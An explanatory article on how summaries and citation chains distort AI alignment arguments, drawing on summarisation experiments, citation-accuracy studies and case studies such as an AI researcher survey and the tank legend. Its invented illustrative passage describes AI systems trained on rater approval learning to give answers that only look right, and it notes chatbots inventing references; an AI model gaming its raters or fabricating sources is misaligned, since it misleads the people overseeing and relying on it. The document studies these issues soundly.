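# Distortion and Loss of Nuance in Summaries of AI Alignment Arguments

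## What a summary of an argument must keep

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to behave as the people who build or use them intend. Researchers define it in several ways, some of which conflict. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives a common definition that covers an AI's "goals, values, and behaviours". Its contributors add that scientists still largely do not understand what goals or values today's systems have, if any, so current research in practice deals only with behaviour.

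Arguments about AI alignment concern what could go wrong if alignment fails, how likely failure is, and what people should do about it. They tend to be long and full of conditions, and most people encounter them in someone else's shorter version. One example is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about how AI might develop over the following years. The AI Futures Project, which wrote it, counted almost a million visitors to the scenario's web page in the first few weeks. *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means*, from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, then introduced a video for people who had not heard of the scenario or "haven't had the time to dig in". 80,000 Hours later reported that the video had passed 10 million views. The two figures cover different periods, and a visit or view doesn't mean that someone reached the end, but many people know the scenario only from the video.

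Such retellings are useful because they can save many readers effort. Olah and Carter (2017) point out in *Research Debt* that an author explains an idea once, but every reader has to work to understand it. They also hold that a good explanation often transforms an idea instead of polishing it, and a writer who transforms an argument may get it wrong.

A source is a specific, dated version of a text in which an author states an argument. A summary is any shorter restatement of a source, from an abstract down to a headline. The writer of a summary, usually with the source open, has to decide what to leave out. An editor, sceptical reader or anyone else judging a summary or a critique has to check whether the source supports it.

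### The parts that can go missing

Suppose a researcher writes the following, which is an invented passage:

> Companies train AI systems by rewarding the answers that human raters approve. Raters cannot reliably check answers to the hardest questions. Unless developers find a better way to check those answers, some systems could learn to give answers that look right instead of answers that are right, and I think it more likely than not that at least one will.

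Her premises are that companies reward approval and that raters cannot check the hardest answers. Her conclusion does not follow if either is removed. If raters could check everything, only correct answers would win approval, and training would not push a system toward answers that merely look correct.

A summary must keep the inference, which is the step from the premises to the conclusion, even though the researcher leaves most of it unstated. Here, the inference is that training strengthens whatever earns reward, and on the hardest questions an answer that only looks right gets as much reward as a correct one. A summary that omits this step leaves the reader with three assertions to take on trust.

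The rest of the passage is mostly caveats, which are stated conditions, limits or degrees of confidence that restrict a claim. "Unless developers find a better way" is a condition. "Some" sets the scope, and so does "the hardest questions", which is easier to overlook. "Could" sets the modality, so the researcher is claiming that the failure is possible. "More likely than not" states how confident she is that at least one system will go wrong, not that systems in general will.

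A summary can report every number correctly and still misstate how confident the authors are. *AI 2027* describes a single course of events, and the AI Futures Project has explained that this modal timeline, the most likely single one, is shorter than its median, the date by which it thinks the chance reaches 50%. It illustrates the difference with shocks that could slow AI down. If a market crash, a war over Taiwan and widespread public unrest each have a 30% chance, none of them belongs in the most likely scenario. But if the three are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A summary that gives the scenario's dates a 50% chance therefore overstates the authors' confidence.

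A summary must keep an argument's definitions, which are easy to lose because the defined word still appears in the summary. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) repeats the philosopher Iason Gabriel's distinction between aligning an AI with instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) locates much of the disagreement in what people are trying to align, rather than in what they want to align it with. On one conception, an AI is aligned if "it does that which we want it to do", so aligning a system amounts to making it better at its tasks. A reader who takes alignment to concern what a system would do when nobody is checking will understand "the new model is better aligned" quite differently.

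A summary can also lose the question the author was answering. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states in a note to its glossary that the definitions apply only to its own use of the terms, not to how anyone else should use them. A summary that cites the glossary as the official definition of alignment treats it as settling how everyone should use the word, which the document declined to do. Likewise, the invented researcher asks what a certain kind of training tends to produce, not whether AI is dangerous overall or whether companies should stop.

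### Six kinds of distortion

A distortion is a change in a summary that would lead a reader to accept or reject something other than what the author claims. Six kinds are common in summaries of alignment arguments. The example sentences are all invented.

| Kind | In the source | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped caveat | Unless developers find a better way to check answers, some systems could learn to mislead raters. | Some systems could learn to mislead raters. |
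| Strengthened claim | Some systems could learn to give answers that only look right. | Some systems will learn to give answers that only look right. |
| Widened scope | Two of the five systems we tested gave wrong answers that looked right. | AI systems give wrong answers that look right. |
| Added motive | The system gives the answers that raters reward. | The system flatters raters to win their trust. |
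| Merged authors | Lee expects this failure within five years; Okafor thinks it possible but remote. | Safety researchers expect this failure within five years. |
| Conclusion swapped for its policy implication | Nobody yet knows how to check the hardest answers. | Governments must ban these systems until someone can check their answers. |

A summary can lose a caveat through deletion alone. The remaining words may still be the author's own, so checking the quotation will not reveal the omission.

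There are better measurements of how often claims are strengthened. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to paraphrase or rewrite single sentences from scientific findings and radiology reports. In one case, a radiologist had written that lung disease, among other diagnoses, might explain an enlarged space behind the breastbone, and the paraphrase attributed the space to lung disease without qualification. Depending on the model and the task, up to 75% of the outputs expressed a different degree of certainty from the original, and most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. All five changed the degree of certainty more often when asked to write up a scientific finding as if for a newspaper than when asked to paraphrase it. Two of them replaced hedged verbs with ones such as "discovered", as science journalists often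 do.

The 75% figure may be too high. Another language model did the scoring, and although its ratings tracked the human consensus better than the average person's did, the human raters agreed only weakly with one another. Such noise can inflate the total number of shifts, but it explains less well why they lean towards certainty.

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original abstracts and articles, looking for three changes in the scope of claims. A summary can turn a quantified finding into a generic one, such as "parental warmth is protective", which doesn't specify "some" or "most". It can put a past-tense result about the people in one study into the present tense, making it seem to hold everywhere. It can also turn a description into a recommendation. The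 first change was the most common. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are poor evidence about current models, but the three changes are easy to look for in anyone's writing.

A summary that turns a description into a recommendation replaces the argument's conclusion with a policy implication. Peters and Chin-Yee note that researchers may have held back a recommendation on purpose, because the evidence did not support one. In alignment, the gap between conclusion and policy is usually wide. Getting from "nobody can check the hardest answers" to a ban requires further premises about whether a ban would work, what its downsides would be and what else governments could do. Two people can agree that raters cannot check the hardest answers and still want opposite laws. If a summary replaces that conclusion with the ban, a reader who dislikes bans will think he has a reason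 to reject the finding about raters too.

When a summary omits attributions, it merges the views of different authors. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes a checklist for scoring summaries, with one item on whether claims stay attributed to particular people or studies or drift towards a "broader consensus". *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a scheme for classifying errors in summaries of conversations, distinguishes confusing one speaker with another from presenting a speaker's claim as fact. These errors are not rare. *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (2026) compared two ways in which language models retell news events, and found lost attribution more often in summaries than in stories, probably because attributions take up words and summaries have to be short. In a debate, if a summary credits both Lee's premise and Okafor's conclusion to "safety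 researchers", a critic can end up refuting a position that nobody holds.

A reader who checks a summary only for missing material will not notice a motive that the summary has added. The motive may be the AI system's or the author's ("she says this to attract funding"). Adding a motive also changes what would count as evidence. The invented researcher predicts that reward will shape the system's answers, whether or not the system intends anything. A critic who has read that the system "flatters raters to win their trust" may look for signs of such a plan, find none and conclude that the researcher was wrong.

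The sentence "AI experts say chatbots will trick us", offered as a summary of her passage, does five of these six things at once.

Critics often call a distorted summary a strawman, which is a claim that is easier to refute than the original and is attributed to someone who did not make it. Strengthening a claim is a common way to create a strawman. For example, changing "some systems could" to "all systems will" allows a single counterexample to refute the claim. A steelman is the strongest nearby version of an argument, whether or not its author gave it. LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about alignment, describes steelmanning as the opposite of strawmanning.

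In a summary, though, a steelman can misrepresent the original author just as a strawman can. *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014) uses the term "iron man" for an inappropriate reconstruction of an opponent's argument in a stronger form. If a summarizer adds better evidence about how often raters err without saying so, readers will credit the researcher with a case she never made, and a fair criticism of her actual text will seem unfair. The improved version does no harm when the summarizer labels it as his own. Steelmanning also differs from passing an Ideological Turing Test, which *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* describes as presenting another person's views as persuasively as that person can.

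### When an omission is fair

Every summary omits most of its source, so an omission is a fault only when it leaves readers accepting or rejecting a different claim from the one the author made. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) has a similar rule for people who grade summaries. Removing context counts as a fault when it changes how a reader interprets the information, but not when it is "merely a simplification".

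In its background section, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* traces the worry about alignment to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 about putting the wrong purpose into a machine. A short summary of the paper's position can leave Wiener out, because the reader would learn less history but still come away with the same view of what the paper defends.

The paper's position is that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions of use, and that even aligned systems do not necessarily make society safe. Without "reliably guarantee" and "open-ended", the first part becomes a claim that alignment is impossible. A reader of that version would conclude that a company could not align a system even for one narrow, well-tested job. The omission fails the test because the paper leaves that possibility open. The paper's title, which contains the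 unqualified phrase "neither solvable", comes close to the same claim, so authors can fail the test when they shorten their own work.

A summary's length is a poor guide to whether it preserves the outcome of a debate. Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, map a debate as a set of speakers' arguments that support or attack proposals. Each proposal starts with a strength of 0.5; support raises it and attacks lower it. They check whether each proposal stays on the same side of 0.5 in a summary. Their worked example has two proposals and six arguments. One summary keeps four of the arguments but omits the attacks on a proposal that the full debate opposed, so that proposal ends up with net support. Another keeps only three arguments, but both proposals stay on the same side of 0.5 as in the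 full debate.

By this measure the shorter summary is more faithful, but it still lost something. In the paper's table of results, the share of arguments in favour of the opposed proposal falls from a quarter to zero, although the accompanying text describes that share as unchanged. A reader of the summary would learn that the proposal fared badly, but might wrongly conclude that nobody argued for it. When a source reports a minority view, a summary must keep that view as well as the verdict.

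The test measures whether a summary is faithful to the argument, not whether the argument is correct. Peters and Chin-Yee likewise judged summaries against the original texts, without asking whether the scientists' own generalizations were justified. A faithful summary of a bad argument keeps its flaw visible. A summarizer who thinks the invented researcher is wrong about raters can say so in a separate sentence, presented as the summarizer's own view.

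The writer of a summary tends to apply the test too leniently, and the judge too strictly. The writer has just read the source and supplies the missing "unless" from memory, so a summary that would mislead other readers seems fine to him. It helps to ask what someone would believe after reading only the summary. The judge compares the summary with the source and can start to see every missing sentence as a distortion. Before objecting, she should be able to name the claim that a reader would wrongly accept or reject.

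## What experiments and citation studies show about retelling

A summarizer who works directly from the source can lose a caveat, and many retellings pass through several summaries. Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019), in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, give the example of a ten-page medical paper that a university condenses into a one-page press release. A newspaper shortens the release to half a page, and someone then mentions the article in a 280-character tweet.

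The tweet will differ from the paper for two reasons. First, ten pages do not fit into 280 characters, so even a writer with the paper open would have to leave most of it out. This loss has been called the summary effect. Second, the person tweeting has read only the newspaper, and so inherits whatever the journalist and the press office got wrong. This additional loss has been called the telephone effect, after the game in which players whisper a message down a line.

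When a news article misreports a study, readers usually can't tell whether the journalist misread the paper or copied another journalist's mistake. In 2006, for example, a trial within the Women's Health Initiative found that a diet lower in fat and higher in fruit, vegetables and grains made little difference to how often women aged 50 to 79 developed certain diseases. Journalists then reported that food had little to do with health.

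### An experiment that separates the two effects

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had paid online workers shorten medical abstracts in chains, where each worker after the first saw only the previous worker's summary. They took 16 abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, four each on vaccination, breast cancer, cardiovascular disease and nutrition, and started eight chains from each abstract. The first worker cut the abstract from about 2,000 characters to about 1,000, and later workers cut it to 500, 250, 125 and finally 64, roughly the length of a headline. The researchers asked workers to convey the most important information, as if telling another person about what they had read.

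For comparison, the researchers collected eight control summaries of each abstract at each length, all written directly from the original. A control worker with a limit of 64 characters has as little room as the last worker in a chain, but has read the whole abstract. The controls therefore show only the summary effect, while the chains show both effects, so the difference between them measures the telephone effect. In a hypothetical example, if 60 of 100 control summaries keep a certain fact and only 40 of 100 chain summaries do, shortening accounts for 40 of the chains' 60 losses, and passing the text from worker to worker accounts for the other 20.

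That gap is the net result of two opposing effects. Chains accumulate errors, but they also make each worker's job easier, since halving a short plain text takes less effort than condensing a page of medical jargon. The researchers considered a simpler design in which every worker would rephrase a text without shortening it, but rejected it because workers could have just copied the text, leaving no telephone effect to measure.

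To score the summaries, the team rewrote each abstract as a list of short factual statements, such as how many people took part or what the study concluded. Three graders then judged whether a summary captured each fact fully, captured only its essence, missed it or contradicted it. The graders were not unanimous in a third of cases, and the team reviewed all the grades by hand. The team also tracked key phrases, such as "mortality", which a computer can search for.

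### What the chains lost

The conclusion suffered most. According to the paper's introduction, at a fixed length, chains represented it correctly about 25 percentage points less often than controls did. The results section gives the gap only as more than 15 points, so the 25-point figure is best treated as rough.

Minor details took the place of conclusions in the chains, so someone at the end of one could easily learn who had taken part in a study without learning what it had found. In the controls, 13% of the facts that survived in full at 64 characters were conclusions and 14% were details about the participants. In the chains, 4% were conclusions and 29% were participant details.

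This may be because a conclusion relates several things to each other, though the experiment did not test that explanation. To report a finding about coffee and death correctly, a summary has to include the coffee, the deaths, the direction of the link and whatever the researchers adjusted for, and get each one right. The participants' age can be repeated correctly without any other detail. Even chain workers whose summary still contained the conclusion were less likely to pass it on than control workers who had read the abstract.

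Knowing the subject helped workers preserve facts only when they summarized the original abstract. All the workers took a quiz on the topic. Among those who summarized the abstract, the top quarter lost significantly fewer facts than the bottom quarter. Within chains, the researchers found no significant difference in facts, although the better-informed workers kept more key phrases. The researchers suggest that earlier workers have already introduced the errors by the time an expert joins a chain. An expert may notice that a sentence looks odd but cannot recover a condition that an earlier summary left out.

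A good summary early in the chain did help. For each abstract and step, the researchers picked the summary that kept the most facts in full and looked at what the next worker made of it. The next worker generally preserved facts as well as the controls did, or better, except for the conclusion and the general description of the treatment or exposure under study. The paper's own abstract reports the benefit but omits these exceptions, so someone who reads only the abstract may think that a good intermediate summary protects the main finding too. The exceptions may be partly due to how the researchers chose the "best" summary. They counted all facts equally, so they could choose a summary that kept everything except the conclusion.

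Keeping the source's own terms also reduced later loss. The researchers paired summaries that preserved about the same amount of factual content but differed in how many key phrases they kept. The summaries with more of the original phrases lost less content in the later steps of the chain, though there was little difference in the first steps. The researchers caution that surviving key phrases are only a stand-in for how closely a worker stuck to the original wording.

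The longer a key phrase had lasted in a chain of retellings, the more likely it was to survive the next one, while facts showed the opposite pattern. A late summary can therefore keep the original terms but change the claim, so searching for familiar terms is a poor test of accuracy.

One online record reverses this finding about wording. The published abstract of *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* compares "abstractive" summaries, which paraphrase, with "extractive" ones, which reuse the source's phrases, and reports that "the latter" are less prone to distortion. The record in the online repository of EPFL, the Swiss university where two of the three authors worked, swaps the two terms but keeps "the latter", so anyone who relies on it will wrongly conclude that paraphrasing is safer.

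### The coffee chain

One of the 16 abstracts came from *Association of Coffee Drinking with Total and Cause-Specific Mortality*, by Freedman, Park and colleagues (2012), a study of 229,119 men and 173,141 women. Its finding is easy to distort when shortened. Coffee drinkers had a higher risk of death before the researchers adjusted for smoking and other differences, but a lower risk afterward. The adjustment matters because smoking raises the risk of death, so if coffee drinkers smoke more than others, they will die sooner on average even if coffee is harmless.

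Horta Ribeiro and colleagues follow one chain of summaries that started from this abstract. The first changes were small. In the second summary, a worker mistyped the number of women as 173,131 and replaced "mortality" with "risk of death". The first two summaries made clear that the study had looked at both overall deaths and deaths from particular causes, but the third mentioned only the risk of death, and the graders marked that fact down from fully to partly captured. The reversal became harder to make out with each shorter summary, and the last one contradicted the study's conclusion.

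Nobody in such a chain has to misunderstand anything badly. In slides for a 2019 workshop, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues showed another summary of the coffee study, without indicating which chain, if any, it belonged to. Its writer reported that the study "initially was positive" and that the results reversed when smoking turned out to be a factor. This is correct in the statistical sense, in which a positive association between coffee and mortality means that the two rise together, but most other people would take "positive" to mean good news. They would conclude that coffee looked healthy until the researchers accounted for smoking, and if they had to cut the text to 64 characters, they might well write that coffee raises the risk of death.

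Even the researchers' own restatement of the conclusion is a little off. In the version they gave their graders, the lower mortality is "in non-smokers", but elsewhere in the paper they say the association reverses when the study accounts for smoking. That adjustment compares people with similar smoking habits, including smokers, while "in non-smokers" limits the finding to one group. The slip hardly affects the experiment's results, but the researchers made it while specifically trying to state the conclusion accurately.

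### How often scientists misreport the work they cite

The workers in the experiment were lay people with a strict character limit. Scientists who cite a paper have more room, know the field and put their names to the result, but they still misreport the paper fairly often. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 studies that compared statements in medical publications with the sources cited for them. The studies covered 32,074 quotations, meaning claims with a reference attached, whether or not they repeat the source's words. Baethge and Jergas estimate that 16.9% were wrong in some way.

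Baethge and Jergas estimate that 8.0% of all quotations, about one in twelve or thirteen, contain major errors, meaning the source does not support the claim at all. Their conference abstract, *Quotation Inaccuracy in Medicine*, gives the overall error rate of 16.9% and continues "Of these, 8.0%" were major inaccuracies. Taken literally, that would be 8% of 16.9%, or roughly one quotation in 74. The full paper rules out this reading, because it calculates the 8.0% separately, using the 36 studies that reported major errors, and describes major errors as about half of the total.

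Error rates varied widely between studies. The calculations imply that a new study of the same kind could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46% of quotations in error. The rates showed no sign of improvement, either over the last ten years or since this kind of research began in the 1980s.

Most of the apparent drop in the error rate since their previous review comes from a change in counting. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) put the total error rate at 25.4%, and the 2025 figure is a third lower. Many of the underlying studies had divided the number of errors by the number of works in the reference list, but authors often cite the same work more than once, which gives them several chances to get it wrong. The 2025 review divides by the number of quotations and estimates that number where a study did not report it. When Baethge and Jergas applied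 the new method to the 28 studies from their 2015 review, they got 17.0%.

The measured error rate also depends on what counts as an error. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, did not count cases where an author merely cited a secondary source, included only studies designed to represent medicine or one of its specialties, and found errors in 14.5% of quotations. He classed almost two thirds of these errors as major. That is about 9% of all quotations, which agrees fairly well with the later estimate. In one of his examples, an author cites an article as evidence that alcohol raises the risk of oesophageal cancer, but the article is about treatment and does not discuss causes.

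Mogull's examples of minor errors are more relevant to arguments. One author wrote that a study had found no link between blood retinol levels and later cancer, but the study had looked only at breast cancer. Mogull treats this as a generalization that does not significantly change the original claim. It is still a distortion, because a reader could think researchers had ruled out a link with lung cancer, on which the study had no evidence. Counts of major errors can therefore miss the widened scope and dropped conditions that do the most harm to an argument.

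Minor errors are also harder to count reliably, so the evidence on serious errors is firmer. Only one study in the 2015 review reported agreement separately for major and minor errors, and its raters agreed poorly about the minor ones.

### How repeated citation can turn a guess into a fact

Besides misquoting sources, authors copy from one another. A secondary quotation cites a work for a claim that came from another source, as when an author cites a review article for a result that the review only reports. Baethge and Jergas estimate that 5.3% of quotations in medicine are secondary. They give several reasons why many researchers count secondary quotations as errors, including that they are often inaccurate.

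Citation distortion occurs when the pattern of references makes a claim look better supported than it is. In an invented example, a researcher writes that AI systems could learn to give answers that only look right to the people rating them. A survey then cites her for the statement that AI systems learn to mislead raters. A policy paper cites the survey for "the known tendency of AI systems to mislead raters", and ten later papers cite the policy paper.

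Anyone who checks one of those ten papers against the policy paper will find that the policy paper supports it, and anyone who checks the policy paper against the survey will find roughly the same. The only serious error is in the survey's account of the original, and all the later citations lead readers away from it. The claim now has a dozen references behind it, but nobody has run an experiment. None of these authors needs to have been dishonest, since each trusted a colleague's reading, as most scholars do.

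The figures for medicine give a rough idea of how quickly such errors could build up. If each step had an independent 8% chance of introducing a serious error, and nobody corrected any, about 22% of claims would have at least one serious error after three steps (1 − 0.92³). Real errors are not independent, since striking or convenient claims probably attract more of them, and people sometimes go back and check. The calculation shows only that a modest error rate can matter a lot over a few steps.

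Some papers are misquoted far more often than average. Jergas and Baethge describe three studies that each examined how later authors cited a single paper. Of 32 references to a 1973 anaesthesiology paper, only 13 agreed with it completely. Serious errors appeared in 53 of 150 references to a paper on hand surgery, and errors appeared in 14 of 121 references to a paper on primary care. Jergas and Baethge excluded these studies from their main estimate because researchers may have chosen the papers for being frequently misquoted. The studies therefore don't indicate the usual error rate, but they do show how often a single much-cited text can be misquoted. This is relevant to AI alignment because much of what people repeat about it comes from a few famous texts.

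A statistic about citation errors may have drifted in the same way. Schneider (2025), in *the handling and citing of the scientific literature is not an afterthought*, quotes an award speech in which Holden Thorp said that 17% of citations "in the general literature" misrepresent the cited paper. That matches the 16.9% from the medical review. If Thorp had the review in mind, he extended a finding about medicine to scholarship as a whole. He may have meant a different study, in which case the statement could be accurate, but the passage names none, so listeners could not check.

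### Language models as retellers

Language models now do a good deal of this retelling. Tests by Belem and colleagues and by Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that when models make errors, they tend to make claims more certain and broader than the original. Both teams compared a model's output with the original text, so neither measured what happens when one model summarizes another's summary.

Repeated retelling may distort claims because errors that lean in one direction accumulate, while errors that scatter evenly cancel out on average. Suppose a model raises a claim's certainty by one notch in 30% of retellings and lowers it by one notch in another 30%. After five retellings, many individual claims will have shifted, but the average will be unchanged. If the model instead raises certainty in 40% of retellings and lowers it in 20%, the average claim will have risen by a full notch. This assumes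 that the lean stays the same at each step, which it might not, because a claim that already sounds certain can't be raised further, and a model may treat its own flat prose differently from a scientist's hedged prose.

Information lost early is a more certain problem. Once a model has shortened "two of the five systems we tested" to "AI systems", anyone working from its summary cannot recover the numbers. An instruction to be accurate does not help, because even the most accurate retelling of the summary will repeat its error.

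Checking citations against their sources may also have become harder. Practical Neurology reports an audit of references that do not exist in any database. About one paper in 2,828 contained at least one in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The rise coincides with the spread of chatbots, which sometimes invent references, but the count doesn't show how these references originated. The affected papers are still a small minority, and inventing a reference is a different fault from misquoting one, but it leaves readers with no source to check.

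### What carries over to alignment arguments

Nearly all of this evidence is medical, so the percentages should not be applied to writing about alignment. There is no basis for saying that a chain of summaries loses the conclusion of an alignment argument 25 percentage points more often than a direct summary does, or that one in six citations in the alignment literature is wrong.

Medical abstracts differ greatly from alignment arguments. An abstract is short and follows a standard order, usually with the conclusion under its own heading. An alignment argument may fill a book, and its author may state the conclusion several times with different conditions. Graders who were not unanimous on a third of their judgments about medical facts would presumably find it even harder to agree on whether a summary preserves an inference.

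People also care more about alignment than paid workers care about somebody else's abstract. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues assume good faith and warn that their results may not hold without it. Some people who retell an argument about AI risk want to alarm readers, and others want readers to laugh at the argument, so both have a reason to drop its conditions.

Most alignment texts are free online, and an author who sees a bad summary can often reply in public within hours. That may make errors easier to correct than in medicine, if readers of the summary also see the reply. Citation counts are of limited use here because podcast guests and forum commenters often repeat arguments without a reference, as people have long done with the story of a neural network that was supposed to detect tanks. Baethge and Jergas note that none of the studies they reviewed counted missing references.

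The basic mechanism does carry over to arguments about AI, because it does not depend on the subject. People who have read only a summary cannot pass on a condition it left out unless they already know it, whether that is an "unless" in an argument about AI or an adjustment for smoking. If a journalist watches the video about *AI 2027* and writes an article, the article is at least two steps from the scenario, and it will lack any condition missing from the video unless the journalist already knows it or looks it up.

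Like a medical conclusion, the conclusion of an alignment argument is probably easy to distort because it depends on several parts being related correctly. So a writer working from someone else's summary, even an excellent one, should go back to the source for at least the conclusion.

The split between phrases and facts probably also applies to alignment. The field has many memorable terms, and the experiment gives some reason to keep them, because summaries that retained the source's wording held up better later on. But if phrases can outlast the claims they stood for, someone who uses the word "misaligned" fluently may have learned it at the end of a long chain of retellings, without any of the original conditions.

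Knowledge at Wharton's *From Facts to Fake News* describes research on an effect that the medical experiment did not measure. Shiri Melumad and colleagues found that retellings grow more negative and more opinionated the further they get from the source, even when the original story was positive. If that holds for arguments about AI, a warning that something could go wrong under certain conditions would tend to become more negative as it spreads, and a reviewer's doubt about one premise could turn into contempt for the whole field after several retellings.

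## Tracing a claim to its source

Going back to the source is easy when a summary links to it. Many claims about AI risk come with no link, or with one that leads to another summary, so anyone who wants to repeat or criticize the claim has to work backwards. A reference alone is no reason to skip the work, given that about one quotation in six in medicine is wrong in some way. The steps are:

1. Find the first statement. Follow the references back to a text whose author offers data, an argument or a first-hand account, and not just someone else's word. Search for names and odd details as well as for the topic.
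2. Find the author's latest version. Authors correct numbers, add conditions and withdraw claims, often on a different page from the one everybody links to. If versions conflict, note both, because critics may dispute which one counts.
3. Establish who still holds the claim. The author may have changed her mind, or may only have been reporting someone else's view.
4. Locate the exact sentence, and copy it with its neighbours and any notes. Conditions often sit a sentence earlier or in an endnote.
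5. List every difference between that sentence and the claim in circulation, including those that look harmless. Only then decide which ones would change what a reader accepts.

Some searches don't find a claim's source. A researcher should stop looking when the earliest text found gives neither evidence nor a reference, the people who repeated the claim early on cannot point to anything older, and new searches keep returning the same pages. The researcher should then write "no source found" and give the earliest version found and the date of the search. The claim may still be true, and someone with access to a better archive may later find its source.

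### Half of AI researchers and a 10% chance of extinction

In 2023 many people heard that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who campaign about the social effects of technology, spread the claim in a talk called "The AI Dilemma" and in a *New York Times* op-ed with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The claim traces back to the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The survey's page lists the op-ed among its notable citations.

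AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. It received 738 responses, some partial, for a 17% response rate. In the questionnaire, it warned that many questions involved substantial uncertainty and asked for "current best guesses".

Three of the questions could lie behind the claim:

| What respondents gave a probability for | Median answer | Share answering 10% or more |
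|---|---|---|
| The long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming such AI exists | 5% | 48% |
| Future AI advances causing human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% | Not reported, but no more than half |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing the same outcome | 10% | Not reported, but at least half |

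Where AI Impacts gives no figure, the last column follows from the median. If the median is 10%, at least half of the answers are 10% or higher. So the claim has a basis in the question about control, and the 48% in the first row is close to half. But the median answer to the question closest to the claim's wording, about AI causing extinction, is 5%.

This is odd, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. AI Impacts suggests that the difference may be noise, since different random groups answered the two questions, or may arise because people tend to find a more specific story more plausible. Either way, a writer who cites only the 10% answer has picked the more alarming of two answers to nearly the same question.

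The fifth step shows several more differences. The claim mentions extinction, but respondents were also counting futures in which people survive with no power over what happens to them. The "AI researchers" are the people who replied, out of those who published at two conferences in one year. "738 researchers" is the wrong base for either extinction question, because AI Impacts showed each question to only a subset of respondents. Its report does not give the size of the subsets, but it links to the anonymized data, so a writer can count the respondents.

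The claim also leaves out the optimistic responses. A quarter of respondents gave "extremely bad" a probability of 0%. On average, respondents gave "extremely bad" 14% and "extremely good" 24%.

A faithful version would say that in a 2022 survey of authors from two machine-learning conferences, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that AI able to outdo human workers at every task would turn out extremely badly for humanity, with human extinction as the example. This is longer and less quotable than the original, but it matches what respondents were asked and would still make many readers worry.

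People also understate the figure by mistake. A median of 5% means that at least half of researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* warns against taking it to mean that about 5% of researchers expect such an outcome.

The second step matters here because AI Impacts has two pages for the 2022 survey. It marks the older one, dated 3 August 2022, as out of date and points readers to a wiki version, last updated in May 2023. The wiki's suggested citation still has the older date.

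In a 2023 successor to the survey, the group wrote to about 20,000 authors from six publication venues, and 2,778 of them, or 15%, answered, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The new survey had three versions of the extinction question, with medians of 5% or 10%. The organizers divided these versions among respondents at random, so only about a quarter answered the one about the next hundred years, but 95% or more answered at least one version. Some readers noticed only the smaller figure and wrongly concluded that few people had answered any question about extinction.

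The same document defends the survey against the suspicion that worried researchers were more likely to reply. The median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. This defence comes from the survey's organizers, but it is a good one, because people who have barely thought about a subject seldom answer a survey to promote it.

IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* quotes the 2023 study as finding that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave a "greater than 10 percent chance" of extinction or severe disempowerment. That wording can't be quite right, because if 51.4% had answered more than 10%, the median for that question would be above 10%, and no question had a median that high. The researchers almost certainly meant "at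 least 10%". IFLScience also calls the 5% figure a mean when it is a median. This error matters because the two can differ widely; in 2022 the mean for "extremely bad" was nearly three times the median.

The share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome was 38% in 2023, down from 48%. Some of the drop may have come from the survey's expansion to authors at four more venues. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and said in its FAQ that the results were still to come, so anyone writing about what AI researchers think now should look for them before using either figure.

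### The neural network that learned the weather

The tank story is a popular parable about AI systems that learn something other than what their makers wanted. Researchers train a neural network to pick out photographs with tanks in them, and it performs very well. Then someone notices that the tank photographs were all taken in one kind of weather and the rest in another, and that the network has learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones.

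Gwern Branwen, who has looked into variants of the tank story, writes at the top of *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* that "this probably never happened". In his short version, the network learns the time of day. In another version, which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky told on video, someone had developed the two rolls of film differently, so one set of pictures was brighter. In Fraser (1998), the scientists keep some photographs in a vault for a final test, which the network passes to their "immense relief".

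Variants do not prove that a story is false, since people also garble true ones. But they make the first statement harder to find, because no one can be sure which details to search for. (Searching for "tank" and "neural net" has the further drawback of bringing up the work of a scientist called David Tank.)

Readers of the LessWrong discussion *Machine learning and unintended consequences* traced the tank story back to a 1992 article, *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*. In that version, the army tries to spot tanks among trees in the early days of the perceptron, a simple kind of neural network. The passage, quoted in the blog post *Detecting Tanks*, opens with "consider the legend", so the earliest printed version they found is already a retelling.

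*Detecting Tanks* also shows how a date can rule out a candidate. A report on a much-reused collection of images looked like the original study until the 1992 article turned up, which showed that the story was in print too early to have come from that collection.

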